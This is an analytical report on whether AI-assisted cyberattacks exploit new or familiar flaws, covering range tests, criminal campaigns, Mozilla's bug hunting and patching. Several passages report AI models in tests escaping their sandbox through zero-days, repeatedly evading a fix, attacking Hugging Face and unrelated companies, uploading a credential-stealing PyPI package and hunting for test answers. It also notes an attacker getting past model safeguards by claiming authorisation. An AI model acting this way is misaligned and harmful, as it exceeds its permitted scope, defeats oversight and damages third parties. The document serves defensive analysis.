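AISI nevertheless regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve on them. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker.

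### One result, two readings

On the narrow view, the Astra models succeeded because the network had flaws. One was an ordinary misconfiguration that the builders had left by accident, and someone who shares Caruana's outlook could call it another unlocked side window. If AISI had noticed and corrected it, the models would have had to break in from outside and might have failed. The missing updates and disabled Windows protections also support this view, since a defender could fix both.

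People who believe in general hacking power can accept all of that and draw the opposite conclusion. They can argue that an intruder's need for a usable flaw is little comfort if even experts can't build a network without one. Specialists spent five months on a small network, with no staff or old equipment to work around, and other experts checked the design. They still left a mistake that gave the attacker a head start. A regional hospital with thousands of machines and two IT staff will certainly have left more.

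The accident is weaker support for this second reading than it looks, because one team made one mistake in an artificial network on its first use. A real company could run its network for years, pay outsiders to attack it, and fix what they found. The history of OpenBSD shows that serious mistakes can survive even that, but an attacker may not always be able to reach them.

The models' performance after the head start is harder to explain under the narrow view. The misconfiguration let them reach the protected services but gave them no password. They still had to defeat systems that experts had deliberately hardened, and both Astra models did so in every run they completed. Those systems must have contained flaws too, which is consistent with the narrow view. But the view also predicted that models would usually fail against hardened systems because so few flaws remain within reach. On this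 network, that prediction held for July's model but not for the two that followed.

### Which of the narrow view's claims suffer

The simulations don't refute the claim that every break-in passes through a flaw, and no result could have. But the claim is now less reassuring, because even a good team can't easily know that its network has no reachable flaw.

The simulations count most against the claim that models are weaker once they are inside a network. Because of the misconfiguration, Zero Energy mainly tested what an intruder does after gaining a foothold. In June, the best models in AgentCyberRange still overlooked passwords in a wiki they had already broken into. Five months later, the Astra models went from an accidental foothold to control of the research network in every completed run, without a human expert to piece together what they found. AISI didn't test whether they could hide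 or keep their access, so they may still be bad at both. They also didn't have to judge which information was valuable, because AISI had told them exactly what to go after.

The evidence is mixed on whether the flaws are familiar. Careless network settings are as familiar as any flaw in computing. But no model had done original research in AISI's earlier ranges, and a defender can't prepare for a technique that a model works out during the attack. Woodward and Rogoyski had written that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound", because the real attacks seen so far had relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Zero Energy doesn't refute them, since the models got their initial access through an error. But once an intruder has a foothold, sound practice in the rest of the network no longer guarantees much protection against the strongest models.

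The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol is the most useful result for deciding whether defenders should spend money on removing flaws. Hardening stopped a model that OpenAI had released only in July and that had scored 94% on easier network attacks. The next model, which OpenAI had rated Critical by 1 September, got through, so the protection against the best models lasted only weeks. It may last much longer against the models that criminals can download. In July, the strongest downloadable model that AISI tested finished even The Last Ones only once in ten attempts.

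The Last Ones is more relevant to the furniture firm than Zero Energy is. The firm has a forgotten server, a shared password and an undivided network, so it resembles the weakly defended company that a downloadable model had already once taken over from start to finish.

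## Real break-ins: which weaknesses were used

Since August 2025, AI companies, victims and outside researchers have described several real break-ins in which a model did much of the hacking. Some were crimes, and in others a model being tested reached the systems of companies not involved in the test. Nobody had planted flaws in these systems, so the break-ins are better evidence of which flaws let intruders in than simulations are.

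### Two early campaigns

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations and extort money from them. The stolen data included health records and government credentials, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic stressed that the model had made many of the decisions, including how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the threats.

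The criminal's way in was less remarkable. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, says the criminal started from compromised VPNs, the services that let staff connect to an office network from elsewhere. It also says that people were still "very much in the loop", which makes the model's role sound smaller than it did in August.

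The November report is mainly about a spying campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The model did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as looking for vulnerabilities, exploiting them, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. The percentage measures only the amount of work. Someone who chooses the target and decides how far to go may do a tenth of the work and still determine whether the campaign achieves anything.

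The model also produced some false findings, including passwords that didn't work and public information labeled as secret, so the spies had to check its output. This supports the narrow view's claim that models are poor at judging what matters, although the evidence comes from a 2025 model. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities only in general terms, so it is hard to tell whether any were new.

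### A novice with fourteen victims

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a much less skilled attacker. He broke into a server and copied his AI agents onto it, and the server's owner noticed and downloaded everything. OALABS, a security research group, received the records of more than 1,000 sessions, most of them with Claude Code. The records show breaches of at least 14 companies in the first half of 2026.

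Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker often gave the model only vague instructions. The model looked up which services the target had exposed, identified likely vulnerabilities, wrote the exploits and collected the data. It also ranked the victims by how much money their data might bring in, though the logs don't show that he made any. He also asked the model to edit his résumé, which contained his full name.

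Part of the OALABS report covers exploits for vulnerabilities that were already public, so at least some of the 14 companies had probably failed to install a fix. The furniture firm's forgotten server, which had a known, two-year-old vulnerability, would have been a good target for this attacker.

He didn't need a leading model either. According to OALABS, he used Claude Opus 4.5 and an older Codex model, both at least a generation behind the best. Their safeguards triggered ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and he usually got past them by claiming the work was authorised. OALABS thinks less restricted models such as Kimi could probably have done the same work. This is close to what the scale view predicts, since an attacker without much skill, money or judgement still got into 14 companies.

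### Skilled attackers with familiar flaws

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes some skilled attackers. Several were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them searched 1.8 million mobile apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code, and gathered more credentials from GitHub. Most of this person's confirmed breaches began with credentials from these two sources.

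The two criminals who broke into Uber in 2016 had no time to use most of the leaked credentials they had. AI has removed much of that time limit. After breaking into one software provider, another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, an intruder with one token stolen from a developer took full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

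Anthropic thinks many commentators focus too much on exploits, because models help attackers at every stage of a break-in. The ShinyHunters cases support this. Using a leaked password takes little skill, so AI saved these criminals the most time after they got in, when they had to understand an unfamiliar system and get the data out. That counts against the narrow view's claim that models help mostly with getting in.

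The same report describes a spying operation that Anthropic linked to Russia. The spies targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They got in mainly by tricking people into approving a login through the ordinary sign-in system for their email. They also used stolen credentials, for instance to get into a North African government agency.

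The spies used familiar weaknesses but hid their work in a newer way. Their AI agents tested the group's malicious programs against security products and altered any that were recognised until they no longer were. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. The NCSC's 2025 prediction that skilled attackers would use AI to avoid detection had already come true for this group. Models may be bad at hiding without preparation, but a skilled group can build a system that gives them the feedback they need.

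### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not yet tell whose it was. The attack came from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, which were looking for the answers to the ExploitGym test they were taking.

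According to OpenAI's later technical report on the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an outside review by the research institute METR counted about 700 agents (separately running copies of the models) that attacked Hugging Face directly over six days.

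The models used zero-days in a service that supplied software packages to get out of OpenAI's test environment, which had no direct connection to the internet. They used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in public to access those users' accounts. They got into Hugging Face's own machines through vulnerabilities in the software that processes users' datasets, and collected more credentials there.

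Hugging Face's account begins with its data processing, because its own defences failed there, while OpenAI's begins with the package service inside its own network. For Hugging Face, the zero-days in that service hardly matter, because a criminal already on the internet doesn't need to escape from a test environment. Someone who holds the narrow view could therefore say that Hugging Face lost control of its machines through exposed credentials and careless handling of strangers' data.

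That reply works only if "familiar" refers to the type of mistake. Software that treats a stranger's data as instructions is an old problem. But OpenAI reports that the models discovered the vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems, so a list of published vulnerabilities would probably not have included them. The zero-days in the package service were also real, and they were in another company's commercial product. So the claim that AI intruders use only known flaws is false, though it describes most of the published cases.

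Repairing one flaw at a time also failed here. In early July, OpenAI's staff discovered that the models had taken over the package service through an unknown vulnerability. The staff blocked that route and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the next day models began reaching the internet through a different vulnerability in the same service.

Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, but its staff contributed a good deal to the break-in. They had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability, trained the research model to be very persistent, and given many of the test runs the same credential for the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alarm, on 5 July, led to the repair that the models soon got around. The next alarm that OpenAI reports came on 19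 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

Hugging Face had noticed sooner, with the help of a model that sorted its security alerts, but the attack came on a weekend. OpenAI found that the models took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrative control over several groups of machines. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

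Several ordinary measures might have stopped the attack or kept it small. OpenAI could have given each test its own credential, or ended the tests in June. Hugging Face could have kept the machines that process strangers' files away from its important credentials, and the users could have cancelled the credentials they had exposed. Limited access did work in at least one place, when a GPT-5.6 agent tried to use a captured credential to see more of Hugging Face's systems and the systems rejected the request.

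OpenAI concluded that agents can successfully attack hardened production systems, but also that they "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". The second conclusion fits the evidence better. Hugging Face's systems were in professional use, but the company had to tighten its access controls and weekend alerts after the break-in, so the incident is weak evidence about how agents would fare against well-hardened systems.

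### Tests that strayed onto the internet

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, and Anthropic later added a fourth, from January 2026. In each one, a model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet connection. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models did not need a zero-day to get out.

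Most of these break-ins took little skill. In the three July cases, the models exploited weak passwords, services that required no password, and other basic security mistakes. One model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It found credentials on a page the company had left exposed and exploited a well-known type of database vulnerability. This fits the scale view, in which an intruder tries thousands of targets and gets into one, although it isn't clear how hard the model tried the others.

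Another victim was attacked because its website had the same name as the fictional company in an exercise, a risk few firms would think to include in their threat model. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and took credentials, and it also reached a database containing several hundred rows of real records.

The incident with Claude Mythos 5 fits the narrow view less well. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malicious code. The package stole credentials from that system, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

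The model set a trap instead of finding an existing way in, as did the intruder who writes to the furniture firm's bookkeeper. But the security company could have prevented the theft in much the same way as the furniture firm. Its scanner had to run software from strangers, so it should not have had access to any valuable credentials.

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup, because the models had said they thought everything was simulated. After a closer look, it backed away from this and now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing in a simulation, and that Mythos 5 in particular ignored strong evidence that the systems were real. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

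Other organisations have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by AISI, which had given it access on purpose. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* reports that a Meta model breached another organisation after a misconfiguration connected it to the internet.

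Live Science adds that no model decided on its own to attack random targets. All of these models had been told to hack something, but the one that scanned 9,000 systems came close to choosing at random once it could not find its own target. The agent that got into the gym's booking system had been given an errand, not a hacking task. Defenders should now count among possible intruders models whose users never intended an attack on anyone outside the task, although the flaws that let them in are mostly the same.

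### The cases side by side

The remedies in the last column are ordinary precautions that would probably have stopped the intruder or limited the damage.

| Case | Way in | New or familiar flaw | What people contributed | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign (reported August 2025) | Compromised remote access | Familiar | Directed the operation throughout | Second proof of identity at login, up-to-date remote-access software |
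| Chinese-linked spying (reported November 2025) | Vulnerabilities, then collected passwords | Unclear | Chose targets and made a few critical decisions | Passwords that each open only one system |
| Novice with 14 victims (2026) | Exposed services with vulnerabilities | At least partly familiar | Gave vague instructions | Installing fixes, closing unused services |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (2026) | Leaked credentials, unpatched systems | Mostly familiar | Ran the searches and demanded ransom | Cancelling leaked credentials, installing fixes |
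| Russian-linked spying (2026) | Deceived staff, stolen credentials | Familiar | Chose targets and refined the agents' instructions | Stricter sign-in rules, limits on each account |
| Hugging Face (July 2026) | Exposed credentials, flaws in data processing; zero-days to leave the test environment | Both | Set up the test, removed safeguards and let it continue | Isolating the processing of strangers' data, ending the test at the first alarm |
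| Anthropic's three July cases (2026) | Weak passwords, unprotected services, a scanner that ran strangers' code | Familiar | Left the internet connection open | Strong passwords, isolating the scanner |

Most of the break-ins in the table relied on known flaws or on deceiving people. Anthropic says it chose its examples of misuse for being notable and novel, and companies have more reason to write about a zero-day than about a weak password. If even these cases mostly involved exposed credentials and missing fixes, ordinary break-ins probably do too. The table therefore supports the narrow view more strongly than a random sample with the same results would.

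But few of these break-ins involved the best models. Anthropic found no criminal hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the period it covered, and the novice used models that were already old. Only the accidents during tests involved models close to the best available at the time, and in two of them, at Hugging Face and on PyPI, the models did much more than try passwords. The crimes are therefore good evidence of what attackers needed until August 2026, but weaker evidence of what criminals could do with a model like the ones that solved Zero Energy.

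### The rise since September

The NCSC's blog post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, covers the months after Anthropic's report on misuse ends. Martin quotes its main finding, that there had been "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

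The attackers used programs, built by others for authorised security testing, that let an AI model operate common security tools. They ran these programs with cheap downloadable models or with commercial models, buying access from illegal resellers. According to the NCSC, the programs gave the typical attacker no new capability, but they were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run. A forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes.

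The victims were not all small or careless organisations. Martin writes that one of these programs was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Faisal (2026) adds in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks the NCSC saw caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold from which agents or people could continue the attack.

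This and the novice's 14 victims are the best real-world evidence for the scale view. The flaws were old and the tools offered nothing new, yet the number of attacks rose. Martin gives no figure for the rise, so it is hard to choose between Joshua Saxe's two remaining scenarios, a somewhat worse situation and a dramatic increase in attacks.

The timing is also slightly puzzling. On 3 November, Martin reported that software makers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Both could be true if attackers used AI for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand, which would increase AI-assisted attacks more than the total. Many of the reports may also have reached the NCSC only in November.

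### Attacks that nobody notices

The NCSC observed that these attacks were noisy, which is good for defenders but makes the evidence harder to interpret. People notice noisy attacks, so the NCSC would hear mostly about those even if many others were quiet.

Suppose half of all AI-assisted attacks are clumsy and half are skilled, and victims notice 90% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the skilled ones. Of every 100 attacks, they would notice 45 clumsy ones and 5 skilled ones. An agency that counted the reports would conclude that 90% of attacks were clumsy, when the real figure was 50%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

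Investigators also have to recognise that a model was involved. Speed and noise are probably among the clearest signs, so a slow and careful AI-assisted attack might look like the work of a person. The NCSC could then have heard about the attack without counting it as AI-assisted.

Much of the other evidence exists because somebody made a mistake. OALABS learned about the novice because he left his records on a stranger's server. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, based its study of criminals' use of AI on records they had left behind in the same way. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these hackers used mostly closed models and ranged across all skill levels, so carelessness isn't limited to beginners. Still, hackers who cover their tracks well are unlikely to appear in such a study.

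AI companies can see some attacks that victims miss, because they keep records of how customers use their models. That was how Anthropic found the Russian-linked spies, who took great care to stay hidden. But a company can investigate only the misuse that its monitoring catches on its own service. A group that runs a downloadable model on its own computers leaves no such records with anyone.

The unseen attacks need not involve new flaws. The Russian-linked group was the most careful attacker described here, and it mostly deceived people and used stolen credentials. Skill at hiding is different from skill at finding zero-days, and a group that can get in quietly with a real password has a good reason to save a zero-day for a harder target. The unseen attacks therefore give more reason to doubt that AI-assisted attacks are noisy than to doubt that they use familiar flaws.

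Clumsy attacks can also go unnoticed. Anthropic found that its models never tried to hide what they had done, and in July it had described their techniques as basic. Yet Anthropic managed to reach two of the victims of the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

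## Whether the supply of flaws can run out

In most of the published break-ins, somebody could have removed the flaw beforehand. But an intruder who can't use one flaw can look for another, so removing a flaw helps only if others are hard to find. The narrow view's advice therefore depends on whether defenders can make flaws scarce.

### How much a partial clean-up helps

Suppose there are *n* separate routes into a network, and an intruder has the same chance *p* of finding and using each one. A route is a whole attack chain, so the furniture firm's three flaws made up one route. The intruder misses any one route with probability 1 − p and misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of getting in is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

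| Routes into the network | Weak searcher (p = 0.01) | Better searcher (p = 0.05) | Strong searcher (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |

Closing ten of the twenty routes nearly halves the risk from a weak intruder but lowers the risk from a strong one only from 99% to 89%. Most of the benefit against a strong intruder comes from closing the last few routes. A firm that had an 18% risk when intruders were weak would have to close 19 of its 20 routes to stay near that level against strong ones. A half-finished clean-up can therefore make the work look useless, because the firm stopped before the closures that reduce the risk most.

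The formula treats the routes as independent, but real ones rarely are. If twenty machines share one flaw in the same program, an intruder can exploit either all of them or none. The strong searcher's chance is then 20% rather than 99%, and installing one update on every machine closes every route.

Shared barriers also matter. Suppose each barrier stops half of the intruders who reach it. If the firm puts a separate barrier on each of its 20 routes, the strong searcher still gets through 88% of the time. If all the routes pass through a single barrier, for instance between the office network and the accounts machine, the searcher gets through 49% of the time.

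*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The first list includes the argument that attackers need only one success, which applies to alternative routes into a system, while the second includes the argument that they must penetrate every defence, which applies to successive barriers. Lohn found the subject too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help.

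Nobody knows *n* for a real network, or even for a single large program. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has made one of the most ambitious public attempts to reduce *n* to zero.

### Mozilla's search for every bug in Firefox

In April 2026, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. A search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes two versions earlier. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). But Mozilla doesn't usually build exploits to test such flaws, and an attacker would still have to escape the sandbox, so the figure shouldn't be read as 180 ways to take over a computer.

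Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could at last find them all. Until then it had considered eliminating exploits unrealistic and had tried only to make them so expensive that hardly anyone could afford one. It reasoned that attackers had benefited from bugs that skilled people could find and automatic tools could not, because an attacker can spend months looking for one bug while a defender has to look for all of them. A model that finds every bug the best people can find takes that advantage away.

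The argument that flaws will run out works only if the best human researchers set the limit on what can be found. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite researcher couldn't have found, and it doubted that future models would reveal unfamiliar kinds of bugs, since people had designed Firefox in modules they could reason about. But Mozilla admitted in May that it had not found all the bugs, and a later model found more of the familiar kinds. In November, EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla rated as high severity.

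The attack that Ament and colleagues tested in the autumn is more worrying. To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM 5.3 needed an unpublished vulnerability as well as the one it learned about from a fix. After more than seven months of searches with the strongest models, Firefox still contained an unknown flaw that was useful to a cheaper model anyone could download. Mozilla then fixed the flaw, which should make the next attack harder. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on computing.

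The number of security fixes might seem to show whether bugs are running out. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counted 167 in Firefox 159, released on 27 October. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 of them as high severity. The total looks like progress from April's 271.

The supply of flaws in Firefox probably isn't running out. Mozilla used to group the bugs it found itself, and three entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. It now lists each one separately, and it has halved the time between major versions from four weeks to two. Allowing for both changes, each version contains roughly 80 repairs per week since the previous version, and the April figure leaves out bugs that outsiders reported. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that published counts alone are not a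 reliable measure of security, partly because software makers don't have to list bugs they find internally.

Even a perfect count would be hard to interpret, because a steady number of repairs could mean that the supply of flaws is enormous, or that it is shrinking while each new model finds flaws that earlier ones could not. Mozilla was still publishing security fixes with Firefox 161 on 24 November, so the search was at least still finding flaws.

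The best evidence for Mozilla's optimism comes from a repair it made before Mythos Preview existed. Researchers had reported several escapes from Firefox's sandbox that relied on the same trick. Mozilla changed the design so that the trick no longer worked, rather than fixing each escape separately. This also blocked some escapes that nobody had yet found. When Mozilla's engineers read the records of the AI search, they found that the models had tried the trick many times and failed.

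### Old bugs and new code

Programmers keep adding code to Firefox, so finding every bug in today's version would not end the supply of flaws. Suppose a software maker removes half of a program's vulnerabilities each year, and new code then adds 100. The total settles at 200, since removing half leaves 100 and the new code adds another 100. If the maker removes 90% a year, the total settles at about 111. Searching the old code even harder then gains very little, and the maker has to catch new mistakes before release.

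Mozilla planned to do this by having models scan each change as programmers submit it. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Bruce Schneier predicts that such checks will become a normal part of writing software. He also expects AI to write more secure code as it improves, so he thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage, after a more dangerous period in the short term.

But Mozilla worries that as AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. This would undermine Mozilla's own case, which relied on people being able to reason about Firefox.

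### Safer languages and mathematical proof

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write fixes and get them to users quickly. A commenter objected that nobody gets correct software by writing incorrect software and then looking for the bugs. On this view, programmers should design a program to be correct and prove that it is.

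A more modest version of this idea is to rewrite old programs in safer languages. C and C++ let programmers make memory-handling mistakes that languages such as Rust mostly prevent, and Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70% of their serious vulnerabilities to such mistakes. Even Mozilla, which led the development of Rust, says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published the *Great Refactor*, a proposal to have AI do much of this rewriting for widely used open-source software.

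If rewriting closed 70% of a network's 20 routes, six would remain, and the strong searcher would still get in 74% of the time. The 70% figure is generous, because a program written in Rust is as easy as any other to install with a bad setting or a weak password. Rewriting helps more where an attacker has to combine two bugs, as in a browser. If 30% of the bugs remain in each of two layers, only 9% of the original pairs remain.

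*Formal verification* goes further by proving mathematically that a program's code meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the program should do. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system, which has roughly 10,000 lines of code and cost several hundred dollars a line. At $400 a line, the Linux kernel's 40 million lines would cost $16 billion, and larger programs tend to cost more per line. AI could make such proofs much cheaper, so price may not be the lasting obstacle.

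### What a proof leaves out

In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, Joshua Saxe (2026) gives several reasons why security bugs would remain even if proofs became easy to produce. Saxe accepts that future AI could find and fix many bugs with little human help. Memory errors are the standard example, because a program should never corrupt its own memory, whatever its purpose. Other bugs are mistakes only because they break a rule that exists outside the program.

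Saxe imagines a hospital database in which only doctors who are American citizens may see patients' records. The program also lets in nurse practitioners who are citizens, but the rule appears nowhere in the code. A model couldn't identify the error from the code alone. Someone would have to supply the rule, and the hospital might never have fully decided what it was.

This kind of bug favours the attacker. The defender needs to know the hospital's rule to recognise the mistake, but an intruder with a nurse practitioner's stolen password can open the records without knowing it. A better model doesn't remove that advantage unless somebody also tells it the rule.

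A proof has a similar weakness, since it holds only under its assumptions. In another of Saxe's examples, programmers prove that a program can't reveal secrets or change protected files as long as the data it receives is safe. They then have it process data from websites they trust. If an intruder takes over one of those websites, the data may no longer be safe, in which case the proof is still correct but no longer applies.

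Somebody could extend the proof to cover the websites, but Saxe points out that modern programs depend on services run by other organisations, which don't share their code. Nobody can check the whole system without making simplifying assumptions about the parts they can't see, and an attacker can look for a case where those assumptions are false.

He also doubts that anyone could tell when the work was finished. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake, who compared looking for bugs to fishing in a murky lake. An angler who stops catching fish may have emptied the lake, or may need a net. Mozilla had tested its browser for years with *fuzzing*, which feeds a program large amounts of unusual input to see whether it crashes. Mythos Preview then found bugs that fuzzing had missed.

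Finally, an intruder may not need a bug. Saxe describes an imaginary AI program that persuades people to hand over their passwords and card details, uses these to buy computing power, and copies itself to persuade more people. Bug-free software would not stop it. The program would still need exposed credentials, which count as flaws here, but it would create new ones as it went, as the intruder who wrote to the furniture firm's bookkeeper did. Because attackers can add to the supply of flaws in this way, defenders can't use it up.

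These are good arguments against the hope that AI will end hacking by finding every flaw. They are weaker against the narrow view, because defenders can benefit long before they reach zero flaws. The furniture firm is fairly safe from thieves once finding its last flaws costs more than its customer records are worth. Saxe himself wants defenders to fix as many bugs as possible, starting where a repair prevents the most harm for its cost. He thinks they could now make it quite expensive for attackers to find a bug before defenders do. Mozilla had a similar aim before it began to hope for more.

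### Repairs that never reach the machine

Schneier wrote in May that attackers would never again be able to use the 271 vulnerabilities Mozilla had fixed. That is true only of up-to-date copies of Firefox. One reader of his April post commented that it had made them realise they hadn't bothered to update the browser on their phone, so the fixes would not protect them until they did.

Firefox is an unusually favourable case, since it has a large security team and an easy way to send out updates. Schneier acknowledges that many systems can't receive updates and that many others could but don't. These include machines that hospitals and utilities can't take offline, and the furniture firm's forgotten test server. A thorough search for vulnerabilities harms such systems at first, because it makes previously unknown flaws public.

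The NCSC expects this to happen on a large scale. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a rush of updates to every kind of software they use, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He blamed decades of "technical debt", meaning old or insecure code that nobody had found time to replace. Models may now quickly uncover flaws that would once have taken years to find. The agency added that organisations may have to stop using some older systems that nobody can secure.

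A patch wave is good news in that defenders are finding flaws, but whether it leaves fewer flaws in use depends on how fast people can write, test and install the fixes. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* says that findings already arrive faster than teams can fix them. Anthropic has a reason to make this claim because it sells tools for this work, but the Firefox experience is consistent with it. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring, and few projects can call on that many. The maintainer of radare2, for example, works on it as a hobby.

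Money would help, though it's unclear how much is needed. A forum post, *patching all security relevant open source software*, estimates that fixing the open-source programs that the internet relies on would cost about $1.9 billion, with a range of $31 million to $168 billion. The post also expresses doubt that anybody will want to pay. The central estimate is about 19 times the $100 million in free usage that Anthropic promised for Project Glasswing, which suggests that the job is large but not absurd for governments and big technology companies to fund. The money would cover only writing the fixes, and somebody would still have to install them.

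### Defences that were only expensive to break

Some defences can fail without containing anything we would normally call a flaw. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the amount of computation needed to split a very large number into the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make it. Anyone who manages this can work out the secret key, even if the software contains no mistakes and the owner has kept the key perfectly safe.

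Better methods and faster computers have made numbers of this kind easier to factor. In 1999, when many websites still used 512-bit keys, researchers factored a 512-bit number of this kind for the first time. In 2020, others factored an 829-bit one, which would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years.

Supporters of the narrow view can fairly answer that standards bodies have advised against even 1024-bit keys for more than a decade, so anyone who still uses a 512-bit key has made a careless choice and could replace it. Longer keys are much harder to break, and these results come nowhere near breaking the 2048-bit keys that are now common. But a 512-bit key was a reasonable choice in 1990. It became a flaw later because attacks got easier, even though the key and the software stayed the same.

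The same thing can happen to many defences at once. In the formula, cheaper attacks raise *p* for every route, which can outweigh a good deal of repair work. If a firm cuts its routes from 20 to 10 while *p* rises from 0.01 to 0.05, its risk goes up from 18% to 40%.

Software makers, too, relied on the difficulty of attacks when they published fixes some days before users received them. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, notes that turning a fix into an attack before users had installed it used to take great skill and quick work. Now that a downloadable model can do it, Mozilla has moved to weekly updates and gone back to keeping certain tests secret until a fix is out, because those tests can reveal how the bug works.

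Mozilla plans to go further by releasing fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. An attacker who learned from a fix how to get past one layer would still have to find an unknown flaw in the next. Mozilla's models will already have searched that layer, and the fewer unknown flaws remain there, the better the plan will work.

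## What follows for defence priorities

Mozilla can put more than 100 people to work on one browser. Most organisations have a small budget and a long list of possible repairs, and they can't know which flaw an intruder will find first.

The evidence on break-ins suggests how defenders might rank their precautions. An attack chain fails when any of its steps fails, so removing a step that many chains share blocks all of them. Automated attackers can try again with little effort, so a precaution that always works is far more useful than one that usually works. Some flaws are unknown even to a program's makers, so the best precautions protect a system whether or not anyone has found the flaw.

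### Which link each measure removes

If the furniture firm takes a service off the internet, outsiders can no longer connect to it and use its flaws, including those that nobody has discovered yet. Closing exposed services therefore gives the most protection for the effort of any measure on the list, and people who hold any of the three views can support it. The hard part is knowing what is exposed, since the firm had forgotten its test server. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to start by identifying which systems they have and which can be reached from the internet. It is most concerned about administrators' login pages, old systems and industrial equipment.

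Some services have to stay exposed, such as a shop's website. Faster patching removes their known vulnerabilities, but firms have less time to patch than they used to. IAPS cites figures showing that the average time from a vulnerability's publication to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026. The average covers only vulnerabilities for which somebody made an exploit, but a firm can't tell in advance which those will be. Patching doesn't protect against zero-days, so people who believe in general hacking power value it less than people who don't.

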